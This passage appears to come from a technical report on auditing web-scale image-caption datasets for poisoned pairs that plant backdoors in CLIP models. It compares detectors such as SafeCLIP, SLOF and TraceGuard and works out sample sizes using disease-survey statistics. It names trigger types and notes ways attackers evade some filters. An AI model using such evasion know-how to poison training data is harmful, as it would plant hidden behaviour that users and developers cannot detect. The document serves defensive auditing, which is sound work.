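People recognise poisoned pairs more easily when they see related pairs together. Huang and colleagues found the repeated birthday-cake image by looking through the pairs that a detector had ranked as most unusual. One picture of a cake with an accurate caption would have looked fine on its own. An auditor can give inspectors some of this context by showing each sampled pair beside its closest matches in the dataset.

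### Scoring the match between image and caption

The simplest automated check uses a trained CLIP model to compute the similarity of each image to its caption, then flags the pairs with the lowest similarity. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this check on 19 attacks. The check found 97% of the poisoned pairs in a patch backdoor attack while flagging under 5% of the clean ones. But it found only 9% of the poisoned pairs in an attack that uses an ordinary word as part of its trigger, and 1% in one that uses a visual concept already present in the images.

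LAION's curators had already dropped pairs with low image-text similarity, so any poison present from the start had passed this test. Repeating the test on the training copy would cover images swapped since then. It takes little compute and could expose crude swaps like those in the LAION-400M experiment, where the captions stayed the same.

SafeCLIP, the training method in *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), filters pairs by the similarity between image and caption. It first trains the model on images and captions separately, then briefly on pairs at a low learning rate, so that the model learns something about ordinary pairs before it can learn much from the poison. It then treats pairs with high similarity as safe and uses them for normal CLIP training. For the rest, the model compares images only with images and captions only with captions, which keeps it from learning a false link between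 the two. In the paper's tests, SafeCLIP cut the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to zero and that of several backdoor attacks from as high as 100% to zero.

Huang and colleagues got much worse results. The filter's area under the ROC curve was 83% when the trigger was a patch, but 46% when the trigger was a photo filter, which is slightly worse than guessing. After SafeCLIP training, the photo-filter backdoor still worked 54.5% of the time, and targeted poisoning worked every time.

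The filter also classifies many clean pairs as risky. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* that this happens to more than 70% of clean pairs when 0.5% of the data are poisoned. That might be tolerable in training, where risky pairs still contribute something, but a list of suspects for the running example would include about 280 million clean pairs.

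Zhang and colleagues propose comparing parts of the image with individual words, because a single list of numbers describing the whole image can miss a small clue. Their method finds the closest overall match between all the image regions and all the words, then gives each image the best-matching caption from a random pool. They report that this cuts attack success to zero in most cases. However, the method doesn't decide which of the original captions were poisoned before replacing them, so it can protect a model but can't tell an auditor how many pairs were poisoned.

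A multimodal model, which takes both images and text as input, can also review the pairs. *VDC* (2023) introduced one such system, the Versatile Data Cleanser. A language model writes questions about the label, such as "Is there a teapot in the picture?", and a multimodal model answers them from the image. The system then scores how well the answers fit the label. A human inspector can check the individual answers, which a similarity score alone does not provide.

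In Li and colleagues' tests, the cleanser found 98% of the patch poison but also flagged 31% of the clean pairs. A newer multimodal model would probably misjudge fewer captions, but it would still have trouble with clean-label poison, because the system looks for mismatches between image and caption, and clean-label pairs have none.

### Comparing with an earlier copy

An auditor with an older copy of the dataset can look for images that have changed. Comparing the old and new images by their CLIP embeddings (the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for them) makes it possible to ignore harmless edits, such as resizing, that would change a hash.

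Many images change for ordinary reasons, which makes the poisoned ones hard to find. If 1,000 of the 175 million images that Carlini and colleagues counted as changed in LAION-400M had been poisoned, inspectors would have needed to look at about 175,000 changed images for each poisoned one. A looser similarity threshold would flag fewer images, but it could miss a small trigger added to an otherwise unchanged picture.

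A change in an image is stronger evidence of poisoning when there are other signs too. An image that changed after its domain expired and no longer fits its caption, for example, deserves a close look. Like a hash check, comparing an image with an older copy misses any poison that was already in that copy.

### Watching how a model responds

Two methods developed for classifiers trained on hand-labelled data look for signs that a model has learned a shortcut. Huang and colleagues tested both on CLIP.

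*Anti-Backdoor Learning* records each example's training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. A trigger is easy to learn, so poisoned examples should reach a low loss early. Huang and colleagues averaged each pair's loss over the first ten passes through the data and treated the pairs with the lowest averages as suspicious. On the patch trigger, the ROC area was only 28%, which means the poisoned pairs usually had a higher loss than the clean ones. One likely reason is that a pair's loss in CLIP training also depends on the other pairs in its batch.

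*Cognitive Distillation* searches each image for the smallest part that still makes the model give the same output. In an ordinary classifier, the trigger alone is often enough, so a very small part is suspicious. Huang and colleagues found the reverse in CLIP, so they treated large parts as suspicious. With that change, the method scored above 97% for most triggers on a ResNet-50 image encoder, but 49% for clean-label poison.

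On the ViT-B-16 encoder, the same rule gave 8% for the patch trigger. Reversing the scores would raise this to 92%, but an auditor who doesn't know which pairs are poisoned can't tell whether to reverse them. The method is also slow because it runs 100 optimisation steps for every image. Scanning Conceptual Captions took 11.2 hours, compared with 4.1 hours for Anti-Backdoor Learning.

### Looking for isolated images

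The detector that Huang and colleagues recommend instead is *local outlier detection*, a general technique for finding data points that are far from their neighbours. It has four steps:

1. Train a CLIP model on the suspect dataset in the normal way.
2. Use the model to turn every image and caption into an embedding, which can be treated as a point in space.
3. For each image, draw a random batch of pairs and find the image's *k* nearest neighbours among the other images and captions in the batch.
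4. Score how isolated the image is, and flag the highest scores.

The simplest score is the *k-distance*, written k-dist(*q*), which is the distance from point *q* to its *k*th nearest neighbour. The researchers used *k* = 16 and batches of 2,048 pairs.

The k-distance alone can be unfair to unusual but harmless images, since some parts of the space are sparse. The *simplified local outlier factor* (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing the point's k-distance with those of its neighbours:

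SLOF(*q*) = (1/*k*) × the sum of k-dist(*q*) / k-dist(*o*) over the *k* nearest neighbours *o*

A score near 1 means the point is about as isolated as its neighbours. Suppose *k* is 2 and five points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The two nearest neighbours of the point at 10 are at 3 and 2, so its k-distance is 8. Those neighbours have k-distances of 2 and 1, so its SLOF is (8/2 + 8/1)/2 = 6. The point at 1 has a k-distance of 1, and its neighbours at 0 and 2 have k-distances of 2 and 1, so its SLOF is (1/2 + 1/1)/2 = 0.75.

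This works for a backdoor even though the poisoned images would be one another's neighbours in the full dataset. They all carry the same trigger, which the model learns as a strong signal, so it places them close together and well away from ordinary images. Close neighbours like these lower a point's SLOF: if the example had two more points at 10.1 and 10.2, the SLOF of the point at 10 would drop from 6 to 1.5.

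Random batching separates poisoned pairs that would otherwise cluster together. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the other 2,047 pairs in a batch are all clean about 81% of the time, and the chance that they include 16 poisoned ones is negligible. Most or all of a poisoned image's neighbours in the batch are therefore clean pairs that lie far from it.

When Huang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 10%, SLOF's area under the ROC curve fell to 63%, because each batch then contained about 200 poisoned pairs. Increasing *k* to 256 brought it back to 99.99%. Rarity makes poisoned pairs harder to find by sampling but easier for SLOF to detect, as long as there are enough of them for the model to learn the trigger.

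### Results and cost of local outlier detection

Huang and colleagues compared the detectors on their poisoned versions of Conceptual Captions. The table gives the areas under the ROC curve for the eight attacks with at most one trigger.

| Attack | Anti-Backdoor Learning, ResNet-50 | Cognitive Distillation, ResNet-50 | SafeCLIP filter, ResNet-50 | SLOF, ResNet-50 | SLOF, ViT-B-16 | k-distance, ViT-B-16 |
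|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 28% | 97% | 83% | 99.9% | 96% | 98% |
| Patch, clean-label | 64% | 49% | 47% | 97% | 71% | 69% |
| Photo filter | 62% | 98% | 46% | 99.6% | 98% | 99% |
| Slight distortion | 56% | 99% | 86% | 99.9% | 97% | 98% |
| Faint overlay | 60% | 99.6% | 57% | 99.9% | 88% | 99.7% |
| Repeating pattern | 57% | 99% | 82% | 99.7% | 97% | 99% |
| Trigger from an image generator | 59% | 98% | 84% | 99.9% | 94% | 91% |
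| Targeted poisoning | 55% | 99.99% | 82% | 99.96% | 99% | 96% |

SLOF was the most consistent method on ResNet-50. The weakest result was about 70%, for clean-label poison on ViT-B-16. This is less worrying because that attack succeeded only 19% of the time on that encoder, so the model may not have learned the trigger well enough to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones. Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 for detection whatever model the developer plans to train later.

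Clean-label poison was also the hardest to find in Conceptual 12M, a larger dataset. SLOF's ROC area was 90% for clean-label poison and 99.5% or higher for the patch and most other triggers.

The scan of Conceptual Captions took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, or one GPU-hour. Training the model that produces the embeddings took about another 100 GPU-hours. If both times grow in proportion to the data, the running example would need around 170 GPU-hours for the scan and 17,000 for the training. A developer who has already trained a model on the data can skip most of this computation, but an outside auditor usually can't.

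Training on a random subset would take less compute. If the whole dataset in the running example had 40,000 poisoned pairs, the number Huang and colleagues used for the patch, a subset of 2.3 million pairs would contain about 230 of them. If the dataset had only 1,000, the subset would contain about six. A model would probably not learn a backdoor from so few, and the poisoned images might then look like any others.

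### Looking for patterns across many pairs

An attacker can make each poisoned pair look ordinary, but the poisoned pairs still have to change the model in the same way. Li and colleagues designed TraceGuard to look for traces of this coordination. It uses a public CLIP model that has never been trained on the suspect data, so it avoids the most computationally demanding step of local outlier detection, which is training a model on that data.

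TraceGuard calculates six features for each pair. Two of them measure whether an image's neighbours have similar captions and whether a caption's neighbours have similar images. An image of a lighthouse captioned "a blue teapot" scores poorly on the first, because the images closest to it have captions about lighthouses. Two more features measure other kinds of disagreement between the image neighbours and the caption neighbours. The last two measure how often a phrase from the caption recurs in the dataset and whether deleting it makes the caption more like those of similar images.

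The program combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place a pair in the top 10%. It uses these counts to choose suspect pairs, then looks for a rare phrase that many of them share or a sharp drop in the feature values. This step can add lower-ranked pairs and drop unrelated ones. The number of pairs removed depends on the data, so the user doesn't have to guess the poisoning rate.

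Li and colleagues compared it with three other filters:

| Method | Patch backdoor found | Targeted poisoning found | Average found over 19 attacks | Average share of clean pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-caption similarity | 97% | 100% | 37% | 4.6% |
| Versatile Data Cleanser | 98% | 32% | 47% | 23% |
| Local outlier detection | 5% | 0% | 7% | 3.8% |
| TraceGuard | 100% | 100% | 98% | 5.4% |

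Li and colleagues found that local outlier detection flagged 4.8% of the patch-poisoned pairs and 4.95% of the clean pairs, which is no better than random flagging. This contradicts the result from Huang and colleagues. The main known difference between the two studies is that Li and colleagues used only 100,000 pairs for this attack. A model trained on so little data may not have learned the trigger.

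Their measurements of attack success fit this explanation. Removing the pairs flagged by local outlier detection cut the success of the patch attack by 62.5 percentage points, even though almost all the poisoned pairs remained. TraceGuard removed all of them, but success fell by only 37.5 points. The backdoor was evidently unstable, so this test is weak evidence against local outlier detection on larger datasets.

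TraceGuard's own results may not carry over to the running example either. When Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate of one attack, TraceGuard found none of the poison at the four rates they tried between zero and 5%, and the highest rate in the running example is 0.01%. An attacker who knows how TraceGuard works can also evade it in some cases. In one attack, using two alternative wordings reduced the share of poison found from 100% to 13%.

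TraceGuard also flags pairs in clean datasets, removing 5% to 10% of the pairs from those with a single source and 20% from a mixture of several sources. A large group of flagged pairs is therefore no evidence that somebody attacked the dataset.

The choice between a public encoder and one trained on the suspect data seems to depend on what the detector compares. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied this in a simpler setting, using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Their attack changed 3% of the labels and none of the images. When it relabelled dogs as cats, checking whether an image's neighbours shared its label gave an area under the ROC curve of 55% with a model trained on the poisoned labels and 97% with a public encoder not trained on the labels.

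The reverse happened with a method that ignores labels and looks for a separate cluster of images within the target class. Its area under the ROC curve was 90% with the poisoned model and 12% with the public encoder. The poisoned model separated the images because it had learned the attack, which the public encoder had not. If the same holds for captions, an auditor should use an independent encoder to check whether captions fit their images, and a model trained on the suspect data to look for hidden triggers.

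### Why a high ROC area can mislead

If the running example contains 40,000 poisoned pairs, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 38,000 of them. It also flags 1% of the 399.96 million clean pairs, about 4 million, so only about 0.9% of the flagged pairs are poisoned.

In general, if *p* is the poisoning rate, the share of flagged pairs that are poisoned is

sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

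When *p* is tiny, most flagged pairs are false alarms unless specificity is extremely close to 100%. If 0.01% of the dataset's pairs are poisoned, this detector would need a specificity of about 99.99% for half the pairs it flags to be poisoned.

The ROC area hides this problem because it averages over the whole ranking, while an inspector reads only the top. For example, a detector could rank 1% of the clean pairs above all the poison and the other 99% below it. Its ROC area would be 99%, but an inspector starting at the top would have to read 4 million clean pairs before reaching the first poisoned one. At five seconds each, that would take about three years of full-time work.

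Huang and colleagues also report how many clean pairs each detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the poisoned pairs. The table applies their figures for SLOF on ResNet-50 to the running example.

| Attack | ROC area | Clean pairs flagged | Share of flagged pairs poisoned, if *D* = 40,000 | The same, if *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint overlay | 99.88% | 120,000 (0.03%) | 24% | 0.8% |
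| Patch | 99.86% | 1 million (0.25%) | 3.7% | 0.09% |
| Patch, clean-label | 97.10% | 45 million (11.23%) | 0.08% | 0.002% |

The ROC areas for the overlay and the patch are almost identical, but the patch produces eight times as many false alarms. Even for the overlay, if the dataset contained 1,000 poisoned pairs, fewer than one in a hundred flagged pairs would be poisoned.

Detectors of poisoned preference data can also have a fairly good ROC area but miss most of the poison when false alarms are kept low. In *The Alignment Illusion*, one detector had an ROC area of 81% but found only 6.4% of the poison at a threshold that flagged 1% of the clean data. None of the six detectors tested found more than 7% at that setting. An auditor comparing detectors should look for the sensitivity at a very low false-alarm rate and give the ROC area little weight.

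False alarms are easier to handle in a sample than in a full scan. A detector with 99% specificity produces about 300 false alarms in a sample of 30,000 pairs, and one person can check them in under half an hour at five seconds each. Missed poison is a harder problem because it changes how large the sample has to be.

### What removing flagged pairs achieves

A developer who only wants a safe model could delete every suspicious pair without checking it. Huang and colleagues tried this with a method closely related to SLOF that also adjusts for how the data spread out around each neighbour. They removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and trained new ResNet-50 models on the rest.

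Attack success fell below 1% for seven of the nine attacks they tested this way. The photo filter still worked 9.6% of the time, and a combination of three triggers with different targets worked 15% of the time. Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed; it fell from 17.0% to 16.2% for the patch attack and rose slightly in some other cases. Many of the deleted pairs, such as those with placeholder images in place of missing photos, were probably of little use.

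In the running example, this would delete 40 million pairs to remove at most 40,000 poisoned ones. That can be reasonable for a developer with data to spare, but it doesn't answer the auditor's question, because 10% of the pairs would be deleted whether or not anyone had poisoned the dataset.

Removing most of the poisoned pairs doesn't always stop an attack. TraceGuard found 91% of the pairs poisoned by *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao and colleagues' caption-poisoning attack. When Li and colleagues trained a model without the detected pairs, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a model trained without any poisoned pairs. This fits the evidence that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the dataset. If a detector removes 95% of 1,000 poisoned pairs, 50 remain, and targeted poisoning has worked with fewer.

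A detector that ranks poison better can also leave a less safe model. Dey and Islam tested two ways of finding wrong labels on their dog-to-cat attack, removing the same number of images with each. Confident Learning, a standard method, had a higher ROC area than a method that measures how well an image fits the average of its class (95.9% against 95.1%). But after retraining, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning, compared with 25.7% with the other method.

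Confident Learning was slightly better over all 50,000 images but worse among the most suspicious few thousand, which were the only ones removed. Performance at the top of the ranking therefore explains much of the result, but not all of it. One variant of the neighbour check beat another even on a measure that focuses on the top of the ranking, yet attacks succeeded slightly more often after its use in both comparisons. In another test, catching 45% of the poisoned labels instead of 28% made the model only about two percentage points safer, a difference that could be due to chance.

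Changing 3% of the labels in a dataset with ten classes is very different from hiding a few hundred pairs among 400 million captions, so these figures don't transfer directly. Dey and Islam recommend judging a detector by the model trained on the data it keeps. Repeating that training for every candidate detector would be extremely expensive at the scale of the running example. A developer could instead plant known poison in a smaller dataset, but should first confirm that the attack works reliably there.

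## Sample sizes when the detector makes mistakes

A detector, whether a person, a program or both, can miss a poisoned pair or flag a clean one. Misses increase the required sample size by a simple factor. False alarms are harder to handle because clean pairs are so common that even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones.

### Allowing for missed poison

A poisoned pair helps the auditor only if it is in the sample and the detector flags it. The chance of both on a single draw is *D*/*N* multiplied by the sensitivity, *Se*. If the detector raises no false alarms, the required sample is therefore the old one divided by *Se*. Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, gives the formula in a form that also works when the sample is a large share of the population:

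n = (N / Se) × (1 − a^(1/D))

As before, *a* is the acceptable chance of missing every poisoned pair. If the detector has 70% sensitivity, the sample needed for a design number of 40,000 grows from 30,000 pairs to about 42,800.

| Sensitivity | Sample for *D* = 40,000 | *D* = 1,000 | *D* = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30,000 | 1.2 million | 4.8 million |
| 95% | 31,500 | 1.3 million | 5.0 million |
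| 70% | 42,800 | 1.7 million | 6.8 million |
| 50% | 59,900 | 2.4 million | 9.5 million |
| 10% | 300,000 | 12 million | 48 million |
| 0% | no sample is enough | no sample is enough | no sample is enough |

An auditor who inspects 30,000 pairs without adjusting for the detector's sensitivity has an 88% chance of finding poison if the sensitivity is 70%, and a 26% chance if it is 10%. If the sample turns up no poison, the auditor also has to divide the upper limit on the number of poisoned pairs by the sensitivity. At 70% sensitivity, this raises the limit from 40,000 to 57,000.

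When there are very few poisoned pairs, even inspecting the whole dataset may miss all of them. Sergeant gives the chance of finding at least one under full inspection as 1 − (1 − *Se*)^*D*, where *Se* is the detector's sensitivity and *D* is the number of poisoned pairs. With three poisoned pairs and a sensitivity of 50%, the chance is 87.5%.

These formulas assume that the detector misses each poisoned pair independently, which is optimistic when one attack produced them all (discussed in the section on clusters). The last row of the table matters most because inspecting more pairs doesn't help if the detector can't recognise an attack at all. Some real detectors come close to this. The image-caption similarity check that caught 97% of patch poison in Li and colleagues' tests caught only 1% of the poison in another attack, and at that rate the smallest audit would need three million pairs.

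### Measuring sensitivity with planted pairs

To measure sensitivity, an auditor can make some poisoned pairs, mix them into the sample at random and count how many the detector flags. Human inspectors shouldn't know which pairs are planted, and the auditor has to keep the planted pairs out of the copy used for training.

If the detector flags 59 out of 59 planted pairs, the auditor can claim a sensitivity of at least 95% with 95% confidence. A detector with a sensitivity of exactly 95% would flag all 59 only 4.8% of the time (0.95^59), and a worse detector would do so even less often. If the detector misses one pair, it must flag 92 out of 93 to support the same claim. At the same confidence level, flagging nine out of nine supports a sensitivity of at least 70%, and flagging 299 out of 299 supports at least 99%.

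Estimating the detector's sensitivity precisely takes many more examples. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a study about planning a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, calculates that it takes 353 animals to measure a sensitivity of about 70% to within five percentage points, and 8,230 to measure it to within one point. An auditor rarely needs this precision, because it is safe to plan with the lower limit of the estimate. Using 95% when the true sensitivity is 99% adds only about 1,300 pairs to the smallest audit.

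The test should resemble the real task as closely as possible. Planting 59 pairs in a sample of 30,000 would make them about 20 times as common as the real poison at the largest design number. This might make inspectors more alert or quicker to call a pair poisoned. Green mentions a similar problem in medicine in *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing*, where pathologists may be more willing to accept a positive result when disease is common in the population.

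Local outlier detection needs a different procedure, because it relies on a model that has learned the trigger. The auditor would learn little from a pair planted after that model was trained, so the auditor has to add the planted pairs to a separate copy of the data, train the detection model on that copy, and discard the copy and the model afterwards.

The main weakness of planting is that the result applies only to the kinds of poison planted. Huang and colleagues needed a much looser threshold to catch 95% of clean-label poison than 95% of patch poison. An auditor who set the threshold using planted patches would therefore miss a much larger share of clean-label poison than of patch poison, and could not tell this from the results on the planted patches.

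It is better to plant at least 59 pairs of each kind of poison and base the sample size on the lowest sensitivity. A mixed batch of 59 measures only the average sensitivity, which can be high even if the detector almost always misses one kind. If the detector catches 95% of patches but 40% of clean-label pairs, the sample should be about 75,000 pairs. The audit report should list the kinds of poison tested, because its detection probability doesn't apply to any others.

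### Telling poison from false alarms by counting

Suppose the detector catches every poisoned pair and has a specificity of 99.9%. In a sample of 30,000 pairs from a dataset with 40,000 poisoned pairs, the detector flags about three poisoned pairs and 30 clean ones. A clean dataset would also produce 33 or more flags about 32% of the time, so the auditor can learn almost nothing from the total about whether the dataset is poisoned.

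A larger sample helps because the gap between the two expected totals grows in proportion to *n*, while the random variation grows only with its square root. Let *f* be the share of pairs flagged in a clean dataset (0.1%) and *g* the share flagged in the poisoned one (0.10999%). To limit both kinds of wrong decision to 5%, the auditor needs about

n = (1.645 × (√f + √g) / (g − f))²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. The answer is roughly 1.1 million pairs, or 38 times the original sample. The detector would flag about 1,140 pairs on average if the dataset were clean and 1,250 if it were poisoned, and the auditor would reject the dataset at anything above about 1,195.

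Veterinary scientists worked out the general version of this problem for surveys meant to show that a herd is free of disease. Earlier surveys had mostly assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, dropped both assumptions. In the terms used here, their formula gives the probability that the detector flags exactly *x* pairs:

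P(x) = Σ over y of [C(D, y) × C(N − D, n − y) / C(N, n)] × Σ over j of [C(y, j) × Se^j × (1 − Se)^(y − j) × C(n − y, x − j) × (1 − Sp)^(x − j) × Sp^(n − y − x + j)]

The first bracket is the hypergeometric probability that the sample contains *y* poisoned pairs. The second is the probability that the detector flags *j* of those and *x* − *j* of the clean pairs, where *Sp* is the specificity. Summing over every combination of *y* and *j* gives the probability that the detector flags *x* pairs in total. For a small sample from a large population, *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* uses a simpler version, where each draw tests positive with probability *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) and *p* is the rate of infection. The estimate of 1.1 million pairs above uses the same simplification.

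The auditor then needs both a sample size and a *cut-point*, the largest number of flags at which the dataset still passes. Green's program starts with a cut-point of zero and finds the smallest sample that would catch an infected herd often enough. If that combination would fail too many healthy herds, the program raises the cut-point by one and searches again. For a herd of 50 with five infected animals, a test with 98% sensitivity and specificity needs a sample of 39 and a cut-point of two to keep the risk of passing an infected herd and the risk of failing a healthy one each below 5%. With a perfect test, 22 animals would be enough.

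As Stevenson explains, a result at or below the cut-point lets the analyst say with 95% confidence that the disease is rarer than the design prevalence. Auditors could say the same about poisoned examples, but only if they know the detector's specificity. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* explains that if the real specificity is higher than assumed, the cut-point is too high and an infected region may pass as free of disease, while a lower specificity may cause a healthy region to fail.

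In the running example, the poison raises the share of flagged pairs by only 0.01 percentage points. If the specificity were 99.91% instead of 99.9%, the drop in false alarms would cancel out the effect of all 40,000 poisoned pairs. Measuring specificity to within 0.005 percentage points would take about 1.5 million pairs known to be clean, and it isn't obvious where an auditor would get them. Counting flags is therefore impractical for finding rare poison.

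### Correcting an estimate for errors

False alarms cause a similar problem when the auditor wants to estimate *D*. If *p* is the true poisoning rate, the share of the sample that the detector flags is, on average,

measured rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term is the poison found and the second is the false alarms. Collecting the terms that contain *p* turns the right-hand side into *p* × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*), so

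p = (measured rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, from a 1978 article on screening tests. Suppose a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags 1,095 pairs in a sample of a million. The uncorrected estimate for the running example would be 438,000 poisoned pairs. The correction lowers the estimated rate to (0.001095 − 0.001) / 0.949, or 0.01%, which is 40,000 pairs.

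Even if the auditor knows both error rates exactly, the 95% interval around this estimate extends about 27,000 pairs in each direction. If the auditor instead estimates the specificity from a test on 100,000 clean pairs, the interval widens to about 87,000 in each direction and includes zero. The estimate can also be negative, as Sergeant warns. If the auditor assumed a specificity of 99.89%, the same 1,095 flags would give an estimate of about −2,000 poisoned pairs.

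*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) analyses these errors in a system that runs daily at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. The system estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks a given rule. It draws a weighted sample of content and labels each item with a language model that can read images.

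When violations are rare, false alarms distort the estimate much more than misses do. If 0.1% of views go to forbidden content, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% and perfect sensitivity would nearly double the estimate. With a sensitivity of 90%, the estimate would be 0.19%, still 90% too high. Misses lower the estimate by at most the share of violations missed, but the relative error from false alarms grows without limit as violations become rarer. At the 0.01% poisoning rate of the running example, the same labeller would give an estimate of about 0.11%, or 11 times the true rate.

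Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure and applies the correction only when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured level. In the running example, the false positive rate would be over nine tenths of the measured level, so an auditor would always need the correction. Dobi and colleagues measure the error rates on a random part of the same sample instead of a convenient set of test cases, because the two may contain different shares of difficult items. They also do most of their checking on items without violations, since most of the error in the corrected estimate comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate.

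Error rates can also vary with the labeller. In tests on one policy, individual language models' sensitivity ranged from 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to four points above it. An auditor who switches models should plant a new set of test pairs.

### Rechecking every flagged pair

The simplest way to deal with false alarms is to recheck each flagged pair more carefully. With only 33 flagged pairs in a sample of 30,000, an inspector has time to enlarge each image, compare it with an older copy and search the dataset for other pairs with the same mark or caption. If the recheck makes no mistakes, it removes the 30 false alarms and leaves the three poisoned pairs. The acceptance number can then be zero again, and a sample of 30,000 pairs is enough.

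The recheck must be very reliable. If it wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, a clean dataset has a 26% chance of failing because of at least one mistake. To keep that risk below 5%, the recheck can wrongly confirm no more than about one false alarm in 600. A vote among several people can help. In the Pinterest tests on the same policy, using the majority vote of three human reviewers instead of a single reviewer raised sensitivity by about three percentage points and lowered the false positive rate by about two.

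A recheck can also wrongly dismiss poisoned pairs. Sergeant's rule for tests in series is to multiply their sensitivities, so if the first check catches 70% of poisoned pairs and the recheck confirms 90% of those, the combined sensitivity is 63%. The smallest audit then needs about 47,500 pairs. USDA APHIS, the US animal and plant health agency, gives similar advice for disease surveys, whose procedures may include repeat tests, confirmation by other laboratories and farm visits. It warns that a procedure with almost no false positives will miss more infected animals, and that the sample size has to allow for this.

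Rechecking also makes estimation easier, because the auditor can divide the number of confirmed finds by the combined sensitivity without first subtracting an uncertain number of false alarms. For example, if that sensitivity is 63%, three confirmed pairs in a sample of 30,000 give an estimate of about 63,000 poisoned pairs in the dataset.

### Scanning the whole dataset, then sampling the flagged pairs

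In a *two-stage design*, an auditor runs the detector on all 400 million pairs, rather than just a sample, and people then inspect a sample of the pairs it flags.

Suppose the scan has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If the dataset contains 40,000 poisoned pairs, the results are:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 38,000 | 3,999,600 | 4,037,600 | 0.94% |
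| Not flagged | 2,000 | 395,960,400 | 395,962,400 | 0.0005% |

About one flagged pair in 106 is poisoned, compared with one in 10,000 in the whole dataset. The auditor draws a simple random sample of *m* flagged pairs and rechecks each one. The chance that all *m* are clean is about (1 − 0.0094)^*m*, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 320. One person can look at that many pairs in half an hour, or in about 11 hours at two minutes each.

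The scan reduces the sample for smaller design numbers by a similar factor:

| Design number | Poisoned pairs flagged | Flagged pairs to recheck | Random sample without a scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 38,000 | 320 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 12,600 | 1.2 million |
| 250 | about 238 | 50,000 | 4.8 million |

The sample size falls by a factor of roughly the detector's sensitivity divided by the share of pairs it flags, here 95% divided by 1%. These sizes are correct only if the recheck identifies every poisoned pair. If it identifies only 90%, the auditor has to divide the sample sizes by 0.9, which raises the first from 320 to about 350.

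The assumption of 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity is reasonable for some attacks but not for others. The false-alarm rates that Huang and colleagues measured for SLOF at 95% sensitivity give the following sample sizes for 40,000 poisoned pairs:

| Attack and image encoder | Clean pairs flagged | Flagged pairs to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning, ResNet-50 | 0.06% | about 20 |
| Patch, ResNet-50 | 0.25% | 80 |
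| Three triggers with different targets, ResNet-50 | 4.4% | 1,400 |
| Clean-label patch, ResNet-50 | 11% | 3,500 |
| Patch, ViT-B-16 | 23% | 7,200 |
| Clean-label patch, ViT-B-16 | 79% | 24,900 |

In the last case, the scan flags most of the dataset, so it saves almost no inspection. The first two rows are much better than the assumed case, though Huang and colleagues chose the thresholds knowing which pairs were poisoned. A real auditor would have to set the thresholds using planted pairs.

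### Sampling the pairs that the scan did not flag

A scan with 95% sensitivity misses 2,000 of the 40,000 poisoned pairs. Even if the developer deleted all four million flagged pairs, the dataset would still contain twice as many poisoned pairs as Carlini and colleagues used to change a model trained on LAION-400M. To leave fewer than 250, the scan would need a sensitivity of about 99.4%.

The auditor would need a separate sample of about 593,000 unflagged pairs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 2,000 poisoned pairs, assuming the inspectors recognise every poisoned pair they see. Inspecting the sample would take one person five or six months at five seconds per pair.

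A smaller sample of unflagged pairs is still useful because the scan may miss the attack entirely. If it flags none of the 40,000 poisoned pairs, they are all among the 396 million unflagged pairs, and a sample of about 30,000 of those has a 95% chance of including at least one. The table shows how this sample and the 320 flagged pairs work together, assuming a specificity of 99% and inspectors who make no mistakes.

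| Sensitivity of the scan | Found among 320 flagged pairs | Found among 30,000 unflagged pairs | Found in either sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 14% | 96% |
| 50% | 80% | 78% | 96% |
| 10% | 27% | 93% | 95% |
| 0% | 0% | 95% | 95% |

Together, the two samples give a detection probability of at least 95% regardless of the scan's sensitivity. This holds only if the inspectors use different evidence from the scan. If both check only for captions that don't match their images, both will miss clean-label poison.

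A clean sample of 30,000 unflagged pairs doesn't confirm that the scan works well, since up to about 40,000 poisoned pairs could remain unflagged. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook handles the same difficulty when it estimates how much forbidden content is left after automated removal. People label roughly 1,000 items a day for each policy, and the system can combine up to 30 days of labels, or about 30,000 items. For some policies, only one item in 10,000 to 100,000 breaks the rules, and on many days the labellers find none. The system therefore reports an upper limit instead of zero.

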